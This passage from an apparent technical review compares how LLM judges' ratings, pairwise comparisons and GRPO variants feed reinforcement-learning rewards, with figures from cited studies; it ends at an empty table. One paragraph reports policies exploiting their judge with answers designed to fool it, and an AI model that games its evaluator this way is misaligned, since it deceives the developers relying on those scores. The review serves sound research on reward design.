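Suppose a judge's underlying scores for two equally good answers are 4.4 and 4.6, but it reports whole numbers, so they become 4 and 5. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the second answer by 7.4, whereas the unrounded scores would multiply them by only 1.5. Rounding therefore makes a slight false preference much stronger, and it can do the same to a small bonus for length.

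Ties on a judge's scale can also hide real differences. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared 21 evaluators of research ideas and found that language models restricted to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas in a pair the same score, in many cases more than 40% to 60% of the time. Reward models with decimal scores tied far less often. For many of the pairs, peer reviews or measures of later impact favoured one idea, so these ties probably reduced discriminative ability more than they improved specificity.

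Defenders of coarse levels could reply that a judge's boundaries don't have to be arbitrary. The rule that documents must support every claim puts the boundary at a distinction the developer cares about, although it gives an answer with one small error the same 0 as an invented answer. The reply is weaker for a scale like UltraFeedback's, where a 4 means minor deviations from the instructions and a 5 means none, because judges can easily disagree about what counts as a deviation.

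Developers could also apply the grouping to the judge. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains reward models that output a probability for each of a fixed set of quality levels, and the score-token probabilities of an ordinary judge offer something similar. A developer could use the expected rating as the score and the spread of the probabilities as its uncertainty. Answers A and B from the previous section, with expected ratings of 3.7 and 4.3, each have a standard deviation of about 0.56, so the probability that their scores are within one point of each other is about 67%. The two answers would share a level with GRM's cut-off of 0.6 but not with Skywork's 0.8, so whether B's lead counts would depend on the developer's settings.

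The spread would also have to reflect the judge's real uncertainty. If the judge explains its rating first, the spread narrows, and the grouping could then treat an unreliable rating as precise.

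## The case for comparisons instead of ratings

A third group would ask judges which of two answers is better instead of asking for ratings, because training uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt. With both finer scores and coarse levels, the judge grades each answer on its own.

### Overall agreement and agreement within a prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its ratings with reference scores over a large pool of answers. Landesberg (2026) shows that this can be misleading in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Three of the four came from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. The ratings' correlation with the reference scores that came with the dataset was 0.47 over the whole pool, but only 0.27 among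 answers to the same prompt.

The gap arises because each rating is the sum of an average for the prompt and a deviation for the particular answer. Some prompts get weak answers from every model, and a judge that notices this agrees with the reference scores without ranking anything. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation combines the two kinds of agreement:

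overall = r_between · √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within · √(0.26 × 0.19)

With r_within at 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. A judge that recognised the difficult prompts equally well but ranked the answers to each prompt at random would still reach about 0.41.

Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that a judge achieves. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74. A judge that ties the first two above the others, then picks between them at random, averages 0.80, so it recovers about 37% of the gain from always picking the best. GPT-5's ratings recovered 21.0%. They tied on about 67% of pairs, and one answer almost never had the top rating to itself.

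Easy cases can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the original four. A pilot with 24 prompts used four answers per prompt from one model, which is closer to training. In that pilot, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings recovered just 2.2%.

### What comparisons recover

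Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare the answers in 7,000 pairs. The prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. (In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which raises the recovery figures.)

The most direct evidence comes from 3,662 pairs that tied on ratings but had different reference scores. GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. So GPT-5 could detect many differences that its ratings didn't show.

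Expected ratings can also break such ties, and they need no extra calls to the judge. In the RewardBench tests described earlier, they favoured the right answer in roughly 70% of tied pairs. The two figures come from different judges and answers, so they don't show which method is better. Averaging repeated ratings did less well in Landesberg's data. With five ratings per answer, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29% in a sample of 500, but the accuracy of the picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

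The advantage of comparisons also disappeared in some tests with four answers per prompt:

| Test | Judge | Recovery with ratings | Recovery with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two answers, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| One of four, some pairs compared, 3,741 prompts | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| One of four, all pairs compared, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| One of four, all pairs compared, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

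In the last two tests, comparisons did worse than ratings and used more than twice as many tokens. These tests were small, and GPT-5's ratings recovered 79.8% in one of them but about 21% in the larger tests. Because results for the same judge and format varied so much, the small tests can't establish which format is better, but they do show that comparisons aren't always better.

A better judge may help as much as a new format. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's ratings recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, compared with 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B's.

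Landesberg also tested whether coarse ratings were to blame by forcing GPT-5's ratings onto a 20-value scale. Recovery stayed at 20.7%, which Landesberg takes as a sign that coarseness isn't the whole problem. But GPT-5 was already using only about 20 values, so the change could hardly have had an effect. In a more informative simulation, rounding a noisy continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding it to five lowered it to 40.8%. Twenty levels would therefore be nearly enough if the judge spread similar answers over them, which GPT-5 didn't do.

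None of these tests involved training a policy. Landesberg expects weak signals within prompts to make training noisier or slower, but presents this as an analogy.

### Why more prompts don't repair ratings

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) explains why some rating errors can't average out, however many prompts are used. Suppose one judge scores a particular model's numbered lists higher than other judges do. It will overrate that model on every prompt, and adding prompts will only make the inflated average more precise.

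Anand studied this with 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) and nine judges, who rated answers from 0 to 5. Reliability here means the share of the variance in systems' average ratings that reflects real differences between systems, as the whole population of judges would see them. With one judge and an unlimited number of prompts, reliability approaches

ceiling = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

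where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance from individual judges' likes and dislikes for particular systems. Only more judges can reduce the effect of σ_sj². On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, the ceiling was 0.60, which means that judges' particular tastes varied two-thirds as much as the systems did.

In a smaller test, four judges compared each of 12 systems with a fixed baseline model, with the answers shown in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The judges disagreed much less when choosing the better answer than when scoring answers. However, the answer shown first had an 8.6-point advantage.

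The contrast with ratings is smaller than it first appears. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. Without those three, the ceiling for ratings was 0.80 on MT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.93 on three other sets of prompts. Better instructions also helped, as using MT-Bench's own judging prompt, 1 to 10 scale and reference answers raised the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data.

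Anand ranks systems, while training has to rank answers from one policy. The argument still applies to a judge's consistent tastes, because when one judge grades a policy's answers to a million prompts, the same tastes affect every grade. But comparisons remove this problem only if the judges agree on the right answer. Judges may agree because they share a bias, which can't be detected from a high ceiling.

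### From verdicts to updates

A developer can train on comparisons by giving each answer +1 for every win and −1 for every loss against the other answers in its group, then using the average as that answer's advantage. If the judge ranks four answers without ties or cycles, their advantages are +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1.

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, analyses which errors in the verdicts matter for training. If every verdict has the same probability ε of being wrong, the expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so a 25% error rate halves it. If the errors fall mainly on close pairs, the clear comparisons keep almost all their weight. In simulated control tasks, flipping 25% of verdicts at random made training collapse, but flipping the same share mostly near ties barely affected it.

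Landesberg's tied pairs follow the second pattern. Close pairs would keep about a third of their signal at 66.3% accuracy, and pairs with large gaps would keep 88% at 94.1% accuracy. This favors breaking ties even with an unreliable judge, because a tie contributes no signal. However, Yu's result assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the size of the gap, so it doesn't cover a judge that consistently prefers a confident tone, for example.

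Yu also trained agents on a language model's verdicts. In all five runs, the agents learned a requirement that the hand-written reward had left out. However, they landed successfully far less often than agents trained on perfect comparisons. Early in training, most attempts were similar failures, and the judge did little better than chance at comparing them.

A larger experiment with language models seems to strongly favour comparisons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*ArenaRL*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan travel with search tools. They argue that ratings bunch together as a policy improves, until the noise in repeated ratings is about as large as the differences between ratings within a group. GRPO with ratings left the model's win rate against answers from strong proprietary models at 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning. Training on rankings from comparisons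 raised it to 41.8%.

Besides using a different format, the judge that compared answers also received the model's reasoning and tool calls, while the judge that rated them received only the final answers. The win rates came from language models comparing answers, which may favour a policy trained on such comparisons. The gain was smaller on three writing benchmarks, where the average score was 80.3 with comparisons and 73.6 with ratings.

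Comparisons also don't prevent a policy from exploiting its judge. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with judges that compared answers. The policy trained with a non-reasoning judge exploited it severely. The policy trained with a reasoning judge scored well on Arena-Hard, but did so with answers designed to fool the judge, as in the experiments with ratings.

### Hidden signal or invented preference?

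A judge forced to choose between two equally good answers will still pick one, and rank-based advantages give that choice as much weight as one based on a real difference.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features determine which answer a judge prefers. They generated answers that followed three formatting instructions, which a program could check, and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four Llama and Qwen models judged only whether the answers followed the instructions, so the original and rewritten answers were equally good by that standard. When rating answers on a 1 to 7 scale, the judges gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When comparing them directly, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, even though the prompt offered that option, and they tended to prefer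 the rewritten answers.

In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of MT-Bench answers and rewrote the judge's less preferred answer, intending to change only its tone. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but only 9% when it rated them.

Some of that difference may arise because ratings are coarse. The judges' ratings were probability-weighted averages, which would almost never tie, so Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded them before counting ties. Rounding would hide a small preference for an assertive answer without removing it from the judge's probabilities. On open-ended prompts, a change of tone can also be a real improvement. Pairs where one answer broke some of the formatting instructions provide stronger evidence. Making the worse answer more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, especially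 when that answer broke only one or two of the three instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate.

Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* studies the same problem by repeating verdicts. Two OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each and also rated every answer 50 times. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average ratings within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Verdicts departed from the majority 13.6% of the time on average, and in one case 56% of the time. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can produce a winner even when the difference between the answers is weak or nonexistent.

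The instability alone doesn't show that the preferences were invented. Random verdicts cancel out, as random errors in ratings do, so a judge that always picks the same winner is more worrying. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. These verdicts could reflect small real differences in quality, or something irrelevant that sways the judge the same way each time. Without known quality scores, we can't tell which by repeating the comparison. The study used pairs of similar answers on purpose, so verdicts would probably be steadier on answers that differ more.

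To test whether comparisons recover a quality signal hidden by tied ratings, a researcher could start with answers of known quality, such as ones that follow all, two, one or none of three checkable instructions. The judge would rate every answer, and the researcher would keep only pairs with tied ratings. The judge would then compare each pair in both orders. If comparisons recover a hidden signal, accuracy on these pairs should be above 50% and rise with the gap in quality. When two answers are equally good, the judge should declare a tie or choose each side about equally often. Adding an irrelevant feature to one answer in such a pair would show whether that feature decides the choice.

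Landesberg's data already cover the first half of the test, with reference scores in place of known quality, and accuracy rose with the gap. About 520 pairs tied on both ratings and reference scores, and GPT-5 called so few ties overall that it must have named a winner in at least 60% of those pairs. Tripathi and colleagues tested equal answers more carefully, but with weaker judges. On this evidence, a forced choice recovers real differences when the gap is large and produces false preferences when there is none, so how much it helps training depends on the proportion of near-equal answers in a policy's samples.

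Asking for a probability instead of a winner might let a judge express uncertainty in close cases, but the probabilities may be unreliable. When Landesberg's judge gave an answer a 60% to 80% chance of being better, that answer was better only 46% of the time.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Judging every answer in a group of G takes G ratings, but comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge reads each pair in both orders. That is 28 or 56 comparisons for a group of 8, and 2,016 or 4,032 for a group of 64, the size used in the original GRPO experiments. Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long with a judge that compared answers as with one that rated them.

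*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a format that compares every answer with a single pivot answer from the group. It needs only G − 1 comparisons per order, but two answers that both beat the pivot may be hard to rank against each other. *ArenaRL* adds a knockout tournament. The policy first writes one answer by greedy decoding, and the judge compares the others with it to produce a rough ranking. The tournament then pairs the highest-ranked answer with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, and an answer's final rank depends mainly on how far it gets. For eight answers, this takes 14 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 28. In a test, policies trained with the tournament reached an average win rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.9% for all pairs and 27.8% for comparisons with a fixed opponent alone.

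Cheap comparison formats are also more vulnerable to cycles, since a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ratings can't have this problem. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) gave two older judges answers from three models at a time. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences did so on 21% to 23%. Tripathi and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in 7.6% of cases for Llama 3 70B and 10.8% for Llama 3 8B.

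If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, comparing all three pairs gives each answer one win and one loss, so they tie harmlessly. In a knockout, the answer that sits out the first match wins. With B as the pivot, A ranks above C despite the judge's preference for C. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs and fitting one strength score per competitor to the results. For rankings of whole models, this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, but it requires the full number of comparisons, which knockouts and pivots avoid.

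A developer can also use comparisons before policy training and ratings during it. *Think Before You Score* (2026) does this for image generation. Its reward model learns from preferences between pairs of images, which teach it to notice small differences, and then scores each image on its own during policy training. The compute needed for scoring therefore grows only in proportion to the group size, and the scores can't form a cycle.

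## The case for treating ratings as ordered steps

A fourth group would keep the whole-number rating, which takes little compute, and change how training uses it. On a 1 to 10 scale, an 8 means the answer passes each yes/no step from "at least 1" to "at least 8" but fails "at least 9". The steps have a fixed order, but the step from 7 to 8 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. This group thinks much of the harm blamed on coarse ratings comes from the arithmetic that GRPO applies to them.

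### Ties and one-point gaps in GRPO

If a judge gives all eight answers to a prompt an 8, every advantage is zero. Now suppose one of the eight gets a 9. The mean rises to 8.125 and the standard deviation to 0.33, which gives

advantage of the 9 = (9 − 8.125) / 0.33 = +2.65

advantage of each 8 = (8 − 8.125) / 0.33 = −0.38

If the other seven answers had each scored 3, the mean would be 3.75 and the standard deviation 1.98, so a lead of six points would produce the same two advantages.

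*ViRA* (2026) proves that if all but one of the N answers in a group have the same rating, the remaining answer's advantage is √(N − 1) in size, however small the difference in rating. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no GRPO advantage in a group of N can be larger. If eight answers are tied, raising one rating by a single point therefore takes the group from having no effect to producing the largest advantage possible for its size.

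That point may be luck. If eight answers all deserve an 8 and the judge has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving each one a 9, all eight scores tie at 8 in 43% of groups. Another 38% of groups contain exactly one 9, which earns the maximum advantage. The same rule gives a lone low score the largest negative advantage. In an example from *ViRA*, twelve answers are all correct and one receives a tiny extra penalty. Its advantage is −3.32, while a wrong answer gets only −1 in a group where half the answers are correct.

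Two well-known variants of GRPO change this arithmetic, but neither can find a preference among tied answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and that DAPO changes which groups take part in the update. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding artificial answers with a reward of zero to a group of tied correct ones. Adding one to a group of eight gives every real answer the same advantage, +0.33, so the policy still doesn't learn which is best.

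### When the judge's score is constant

Subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to every rating. *SAPD* (2026) points out that this holds with or without the division. A judge that gives every answer an 8 therefore contributes nothing to the reward, even when the developer adds its score to another reward, such as a test of correctness.

The rest of the training objective still acts on a tied group, though. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts for language-model agents into six bins by how much each prompt's rewards varied. The part of the update that came from rewards grew with this variation, while the part from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was about the same in every bin. The penalty and bonus dominated when rewards barely differed, and *RAGEN-2* argues that this pushes the model towards stock reasoning that ignores the prompt. Updating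 only on the prompts with the most varied rewards gave better results.

A score that varies for the wrong reasons can be worse than a constant one. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write reasoning for a second, fixed model that then wrote code. With test results as the only reward, the pair solved 52.3% of problems. Adding a reward model's score for the quality of the reasoning, with equal weight, lowered this to 51.6%. A constant score would have left GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the real score did slightly worse than a constant one should have. One possible reason is that when every answer in a group passes the tests, only the quality score varies, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns even small differences in that score into large advantages. When the score was weighted by how much the reasoning helped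 the second model, the pair solved 54.9%.

### Why the division magnifies noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, model each reward as the answer's true quality plus random noise, so the variance within a group is roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise. Dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation gives every group a variance of one, however much of that variance comes from noise.

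Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of half a rating point. If the true ratings of a prompt's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, noise makes up 6% of the variance. If the judge compresses those differences to 0.2 points, noise makes up 86%. After each group's ratings are divided by their standard deviation, the noise in the compressed group is almost four times as large as in the other group.

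Within each group, the division scales quality and noise by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. It does change how much the groups count relative to each other. The group with the wide spread would otherwise have almost four times as much influence on the policy. After the division, both groups count equally, although one consists mostly of noise.

The division does damage when the judge compresses quality differences but not its own random errors. If the judge halves both, the division undoes the halving and does no damage. *SAPD* leaves out the division but cautions that a small spread doesn't prove scores are uncertain, and that the division isn't always harmful.

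Tests of removing the division have had mixed results. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a reward model's decimal scores. Without the division, the model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 61.1% to 68.1% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the change made little difference. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that removing the division helped when most answers to a prompt got the same reward, as on easy problems, and hardly mattered when rewards varied more.

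In *GDPO* (2026), removing the division made results worse. A small Qwen model learned to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, 76.3% of its outputs had the correct format when training included the division, and none did when it was removed. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.3%.

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, with rewards based on the titles Reddit users had suggested. If the reward is the share of users who named a title, dividing by each group's standard deviation can give a title named by one person in 40 the same advantage as one named by all 40. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. But in a later setup that controlled the length of the lists, dividing by each group's standard deviation did slightly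 better than using one scale for the whole batch (22.5% against 22.0% of the users' titles recovered). Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore describe the 40-fold inflation as a worst case. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), a model trained on survey questions did equally well with and without the division in groups of two, and slightly worse with it in groups of four.

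Removal has helped most when rewards are bunched and noisy, as a judge's ratings often are. But most of those rewards came from reward models or automatic checks, so the evidence that it helps with whole-number ratings is indirect.

### One advantage for each step

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, propose a different repair. They turn a rating r on a scale from 1 to K into K yes/no results, one for each step k. The result for step k is 1 if r is at least k and 0 otherwise. For each step, they compute an advantage within the group, then add the steps up:

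advantage at step k = (result − share of the group that passes) / standard deviation of the results

total advantage = Σ w_k · (advantage at step k)

The weights w_k can all be 1. Steps that every answer passes, or every answer fails, contribute nothing.

When one answer is rated 9 and the other seven are rated 8, only step 9 separates them. One answer in eight passes that step, so the top answer gets an advantage of +2.65, as in GRPO. If the other seven are rated 3 instead, six steps separate them from the top answer, from 4 to 9. Each step adds 2.65 to the top answer's advantage, for a total of +15.87. The table shows the advantage of the first answer in each group, before any scaling across the batch.

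| Ratings | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Steps, equal weights | Steps, Gini weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and seven 8s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and seven 8s | 2.65 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 4.27 |
| 9 and seven 3s | 2.65 | 5.25 | 15.87 | 21.56 |

With equal weights, the six-point lead now counts six times as much as the one-point lead. The tied group still yields nothing.

The last column uses one of two weighting schemes that Patel and colleagues designed:

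Gini weight = √k · (0.1 + 4μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the share of the group that passes step k. A step's weight is largest when half the group passes it, and the factor √k gives more weight to higher steps. The other scheme, Gini-Median, also shrinks the weights of steps below the group's median rating, on the grounds that the policy has already learned them.

After adding up the steps, Patel and colleagues rescale all the advantages in the batch together. The operation comes from *GDPO*, and *JudgePanel* (2026) describes it as subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Because every group's advantages already average zero, this changes their overall size but not the ratio between the one-point and six-point leads.

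Ordered steps are attractive mainly because they limit the effect of a single bad rating. If the judge misreads one of the 8s in the group with a 9 and seven 8s, and gives it a 3, the standard deviation in GRPO jumps and the 9's lead over the remaining 8s falls from 3.02 to 0.58. With steps and equal weights, the lead stays at 3.02 because the error affects only steps 4 to 8. At step 9, one answer still passes and seven still fail.

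The error still affects the misread answer itself, which gets an advantage of −13.6 with equal weights and −17.9 with Gini weights. The median scheme reduces the Gini figure to −10.9. Capping the size of each advantage would limit this damage, and GRPO has a built-in cap.

Patel and colleagues also extend the method to decimal scores by weighting each step by its size. This would answer the objection that GRPO treats expected ratings of 4.00 and 4.01 the same as 3.7 and 4.3. In a group of two answers, the steps give advantages of ±0.01 in the first case and ±0.6 in the second. Patel and colleagues trained only on whole numbers, so nobody knows yet whether the method works with decimal scores.

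### How noisy was the judge?

To test how consistently a judge ranks answers, Patel and colleagues took 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts and sampled eight answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then rated every answer 16 times from 1 to 10. They measured how well the 16 rounds of ratings agreed on the ranking of the eight answers using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The median W was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between any two rounds. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9.

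A low W can also mean that the answers are about equally good. All eight came from one model, so for many prompts they may have differed little in quality. The ratings for single answers are stronger evidence of noise, since their standard deviation reached about 4.5 points in the worst cases. On a 1 to 10 scale, this requires roughly half the ratings to be 1s and half to be 10s.

The judging prompt probably contributed to these swings. It called for the lowest score, 1, for any answer that broke a requirement such as factual accuracy, and the judge had to rate the answer without reasoning first. If the judge could not reliably assess one fact, its rating could easily alternate between very high and 1. These errors are the hardest for the method to limit because they cross many steps of the scale.

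### Training results

Patel and colleagues trained two Qwen models on UltraFeedback prompts with this judge, using eight answers per prompt and one rating per answer. They compared using steps against GRPO and MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. When they added steps to MaxRL, they divided each step's result by that step's mean.

The trained models were evaluated on three tests. FACTS checks whether long answers stick to a supplied document, AlpacaEval gives the win rate against the same model before this training, and IFEval measures instruction following. Each cell below shows the scores in per cent for the standard method, steps with Gini weights and steps with Gini-Median weights, in that order.

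| Model and method | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0 / 20.1 / 20.0 | 56.9 / 57.1 / 58.1 | 64.8 / 65.3 / 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2 / 16.0 / 16.3 | 53.2 / 56.9 / 57.2 | 66.1 / 64.5 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2 / 13.0 / 13.0 | 55.3 / 56.6 / 56.4 | 65.2 / 64.7 / 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7 / 12.7 / 13.3 | 55.3 / 56.3 / 56.0 | 64.3 / 65.4 / 66.4 |

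Treating ratings as ordered steps did better in most comparisons and needed no extra compute per training step. But the differences from GRPO in the table range only from −0.5 to +1.3 points, and on IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B lost about 1.6 points when ordered steps replaced plain MaxRL. The largest gain Patel and colleagues report, on FACTS, is a 14.8% relative improvement over MaxRL, which amounts to 2.1 points. They give no error bars. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 57% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than any of the table's gains over GRPO on that test.

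Reward also dropped suddenly about 60% of the way through the GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, while the runs that treated ratings as ordered steps stayed stable. This difference could be the benefit that the theory predicts, or the GRPO run could have been unlucky. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show which explanation is right.

One of Patel and colleagues' own experiments gives reason to doubt their explanation that the gains come from containing the judge's noise. They had the judge rate each answer up to 32 times and trained on the most common rating, which should remove much of the noise. If their explanation were right, the steps' lead over MaxRL should then have shrunk. Instead, the AlpacaEval lead of the Gini-Median version grew from 4.0 points with one rating to more than 5 with 32.

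In the same experiment, treating a single rating as ordered steps (56.9% and 57.2%) beat MaxRL with the majority of 16 ratings (54.6%). But plain GRPO with a single rating also scored 56.9%, so a weak MaxRL baseline may explain much of this lead. MaxRL was designed for pass/fail rewards, and its advantages shrink when all the ratings are high, even if the gaps between them stay the same.

The elaborate weights don't seem to matter much either. With GRPO's normalisation and equal weights, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.8% over the three tests, between its averages with Gini (47.5%) and Gini-Median (48.1%) weights. Equal weights also gave the best AlpacaEval score of the three weightings (59.3%).

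### Ranks and pass marks

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also relies on the order of the ratings and discards the sizes of the gaps between them. It ranks the answers in a group and spaces their advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst. In GPT-5's comparisons of the final policies, the GOPO policy beat the GRPO policy on 49% to 59% of prompts, depending on the model, task and sampling temperature.

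Some of that lead may come from larger updates. With eight answers, the average squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 in GRPO, and Choi and colleagues link larger updates to faster progress. The method also suits reward models better than judges, because reward models' scores almost never tie. If a judge gives all eight answers a score of 8 and the software breaks the ties arbitrarily, one answer gets +2 and another gets −2.

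Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object to judging answers only against their group. If seven answers get a 2 and one gets a 3, GRPO gives the 3 an advantage of +2.65, though it is still a bad answer. Treating the ratings as ordered steps also favours the 3. *CoRPO* subtracts the group mean or a fixed pass mark, whichever is higher. With a pass mark of 6, the 3 gets −3 and each 2 gets −4 before any normalisation. Even a group of tied 2s now affects training, because every answer in it becomes less likely. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way on coding did better on maths than models trained with GRPO, and those trained on maths did better on coding. However, setting a pass mark requires a clear notion of failure, which essays and advice often lack.

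### Where the equal spacing goes

Patel and colleagues say that their method drops the assumption of a linear rating scale. We can check this claim with a group of answers that the steps divide unevenly. Suppose eight answers get ratings of 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. Half of them reach step 8, but only one reaches step 9. The table shows how much each one-point difference adds to an answer's advantage.

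| Method | From 7 to 8 | From 8 to 9 | Second gap relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Steps, equal weights | 2.00 | 3.02 | 1.51 |
| Steps, Gini weights | 6.22 | 4.88 | 0.78 |
| Steps with MaxRL's division, equal weights | 2.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |

GRPO treats the two gaps as equal. Treating ratings as ordered steps makes the gaps unequal, but their new sizes depend on how many of the sampled answers pass each step and on the developer's choice of normalisation and weights, not on how much better a 9 is than an 8. If four of the eight answers had got a 9, the step from 8 to 9 would count for less with equal weights and for more with Gini weights.

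The assumption is also visible in the mathematics. Patel and colleagues prove that GRPO's updates on ratings with several levels don't climb towards the maximum of any single objective. For pass/fail results they do, so a sum of pass/fail steps has an objective as well. For one prompt and large groups, it is

(2/π) · Σ Δ_m · arcsin √P_m

where P_m is the probability that the policy's answer gets a rating of at least m, and Δ_m is the size of the step from m − 1 to m. On a whole-number scale every Δ_m is 1, which is the assumption of equal spacing. The Gini weights multiply it by another factor. The arcsine makes progress on rare achievements count for more. Raising P_m from 5% to 15% adds 1.7 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%.

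This result doesn't cover the policies that Patel and colleagues trained. They acknowledge that scaling across the batch and using the median in the Gini-Median weights each break the guarantee, and they suggest replacements for both.

The steps may also improve on a simpler fix, GRPO without the division, by less than the results suggest. In the group with the misread 3, equal-weight steps give exactly 3.02 times the advantages that GRPO without the division gives. In groups of two answers, the two methods' advantages are always proportional. They differ by more than a constant factor only when some steps split the group more evenly than others. GRPO without the division, scaled across the batch in the same way, would therefore be the most informative baseline, but Patel and colleagues compared their method only with standard GRPO and MaxRL.

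Treating ratings as ordered steps lets developers use better information about the spacing between levels when they have it. A developer who thinks that going from 3 to 4 on UltraFeedback's scale matters twice as much as going from 4 to 5 can set Δ_m accordingly, without changing the judge or the ratings. The values have to come from another source, such as human grades or a statistical model that learns the boundaries between levels from data.

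## Do finer ratings train better policies?

Supporters of finer scores expect a policy to improve when its judge separates more answers. Those who prefer coarse levels expect the policy to pick up more of the judge's quirks instead. Only a few studies have tested this by training policies on both kinds of score.

### True/false verdicts against ratings from 0 to 10

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had used language models to write in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get, and one of its criteria is that the answer uses the patient's weight and three blood values correctly.

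The judge checked one criterion per call. It either gave a true/false verdict or rated from 0 to 10 how fully the answer met the criterion, and the weighted total became the reward. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on four test sets. The table shows the scores in per cent, first for policies trained on true/false verdicts and then for those trained on ratings, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

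| Policy | Training judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
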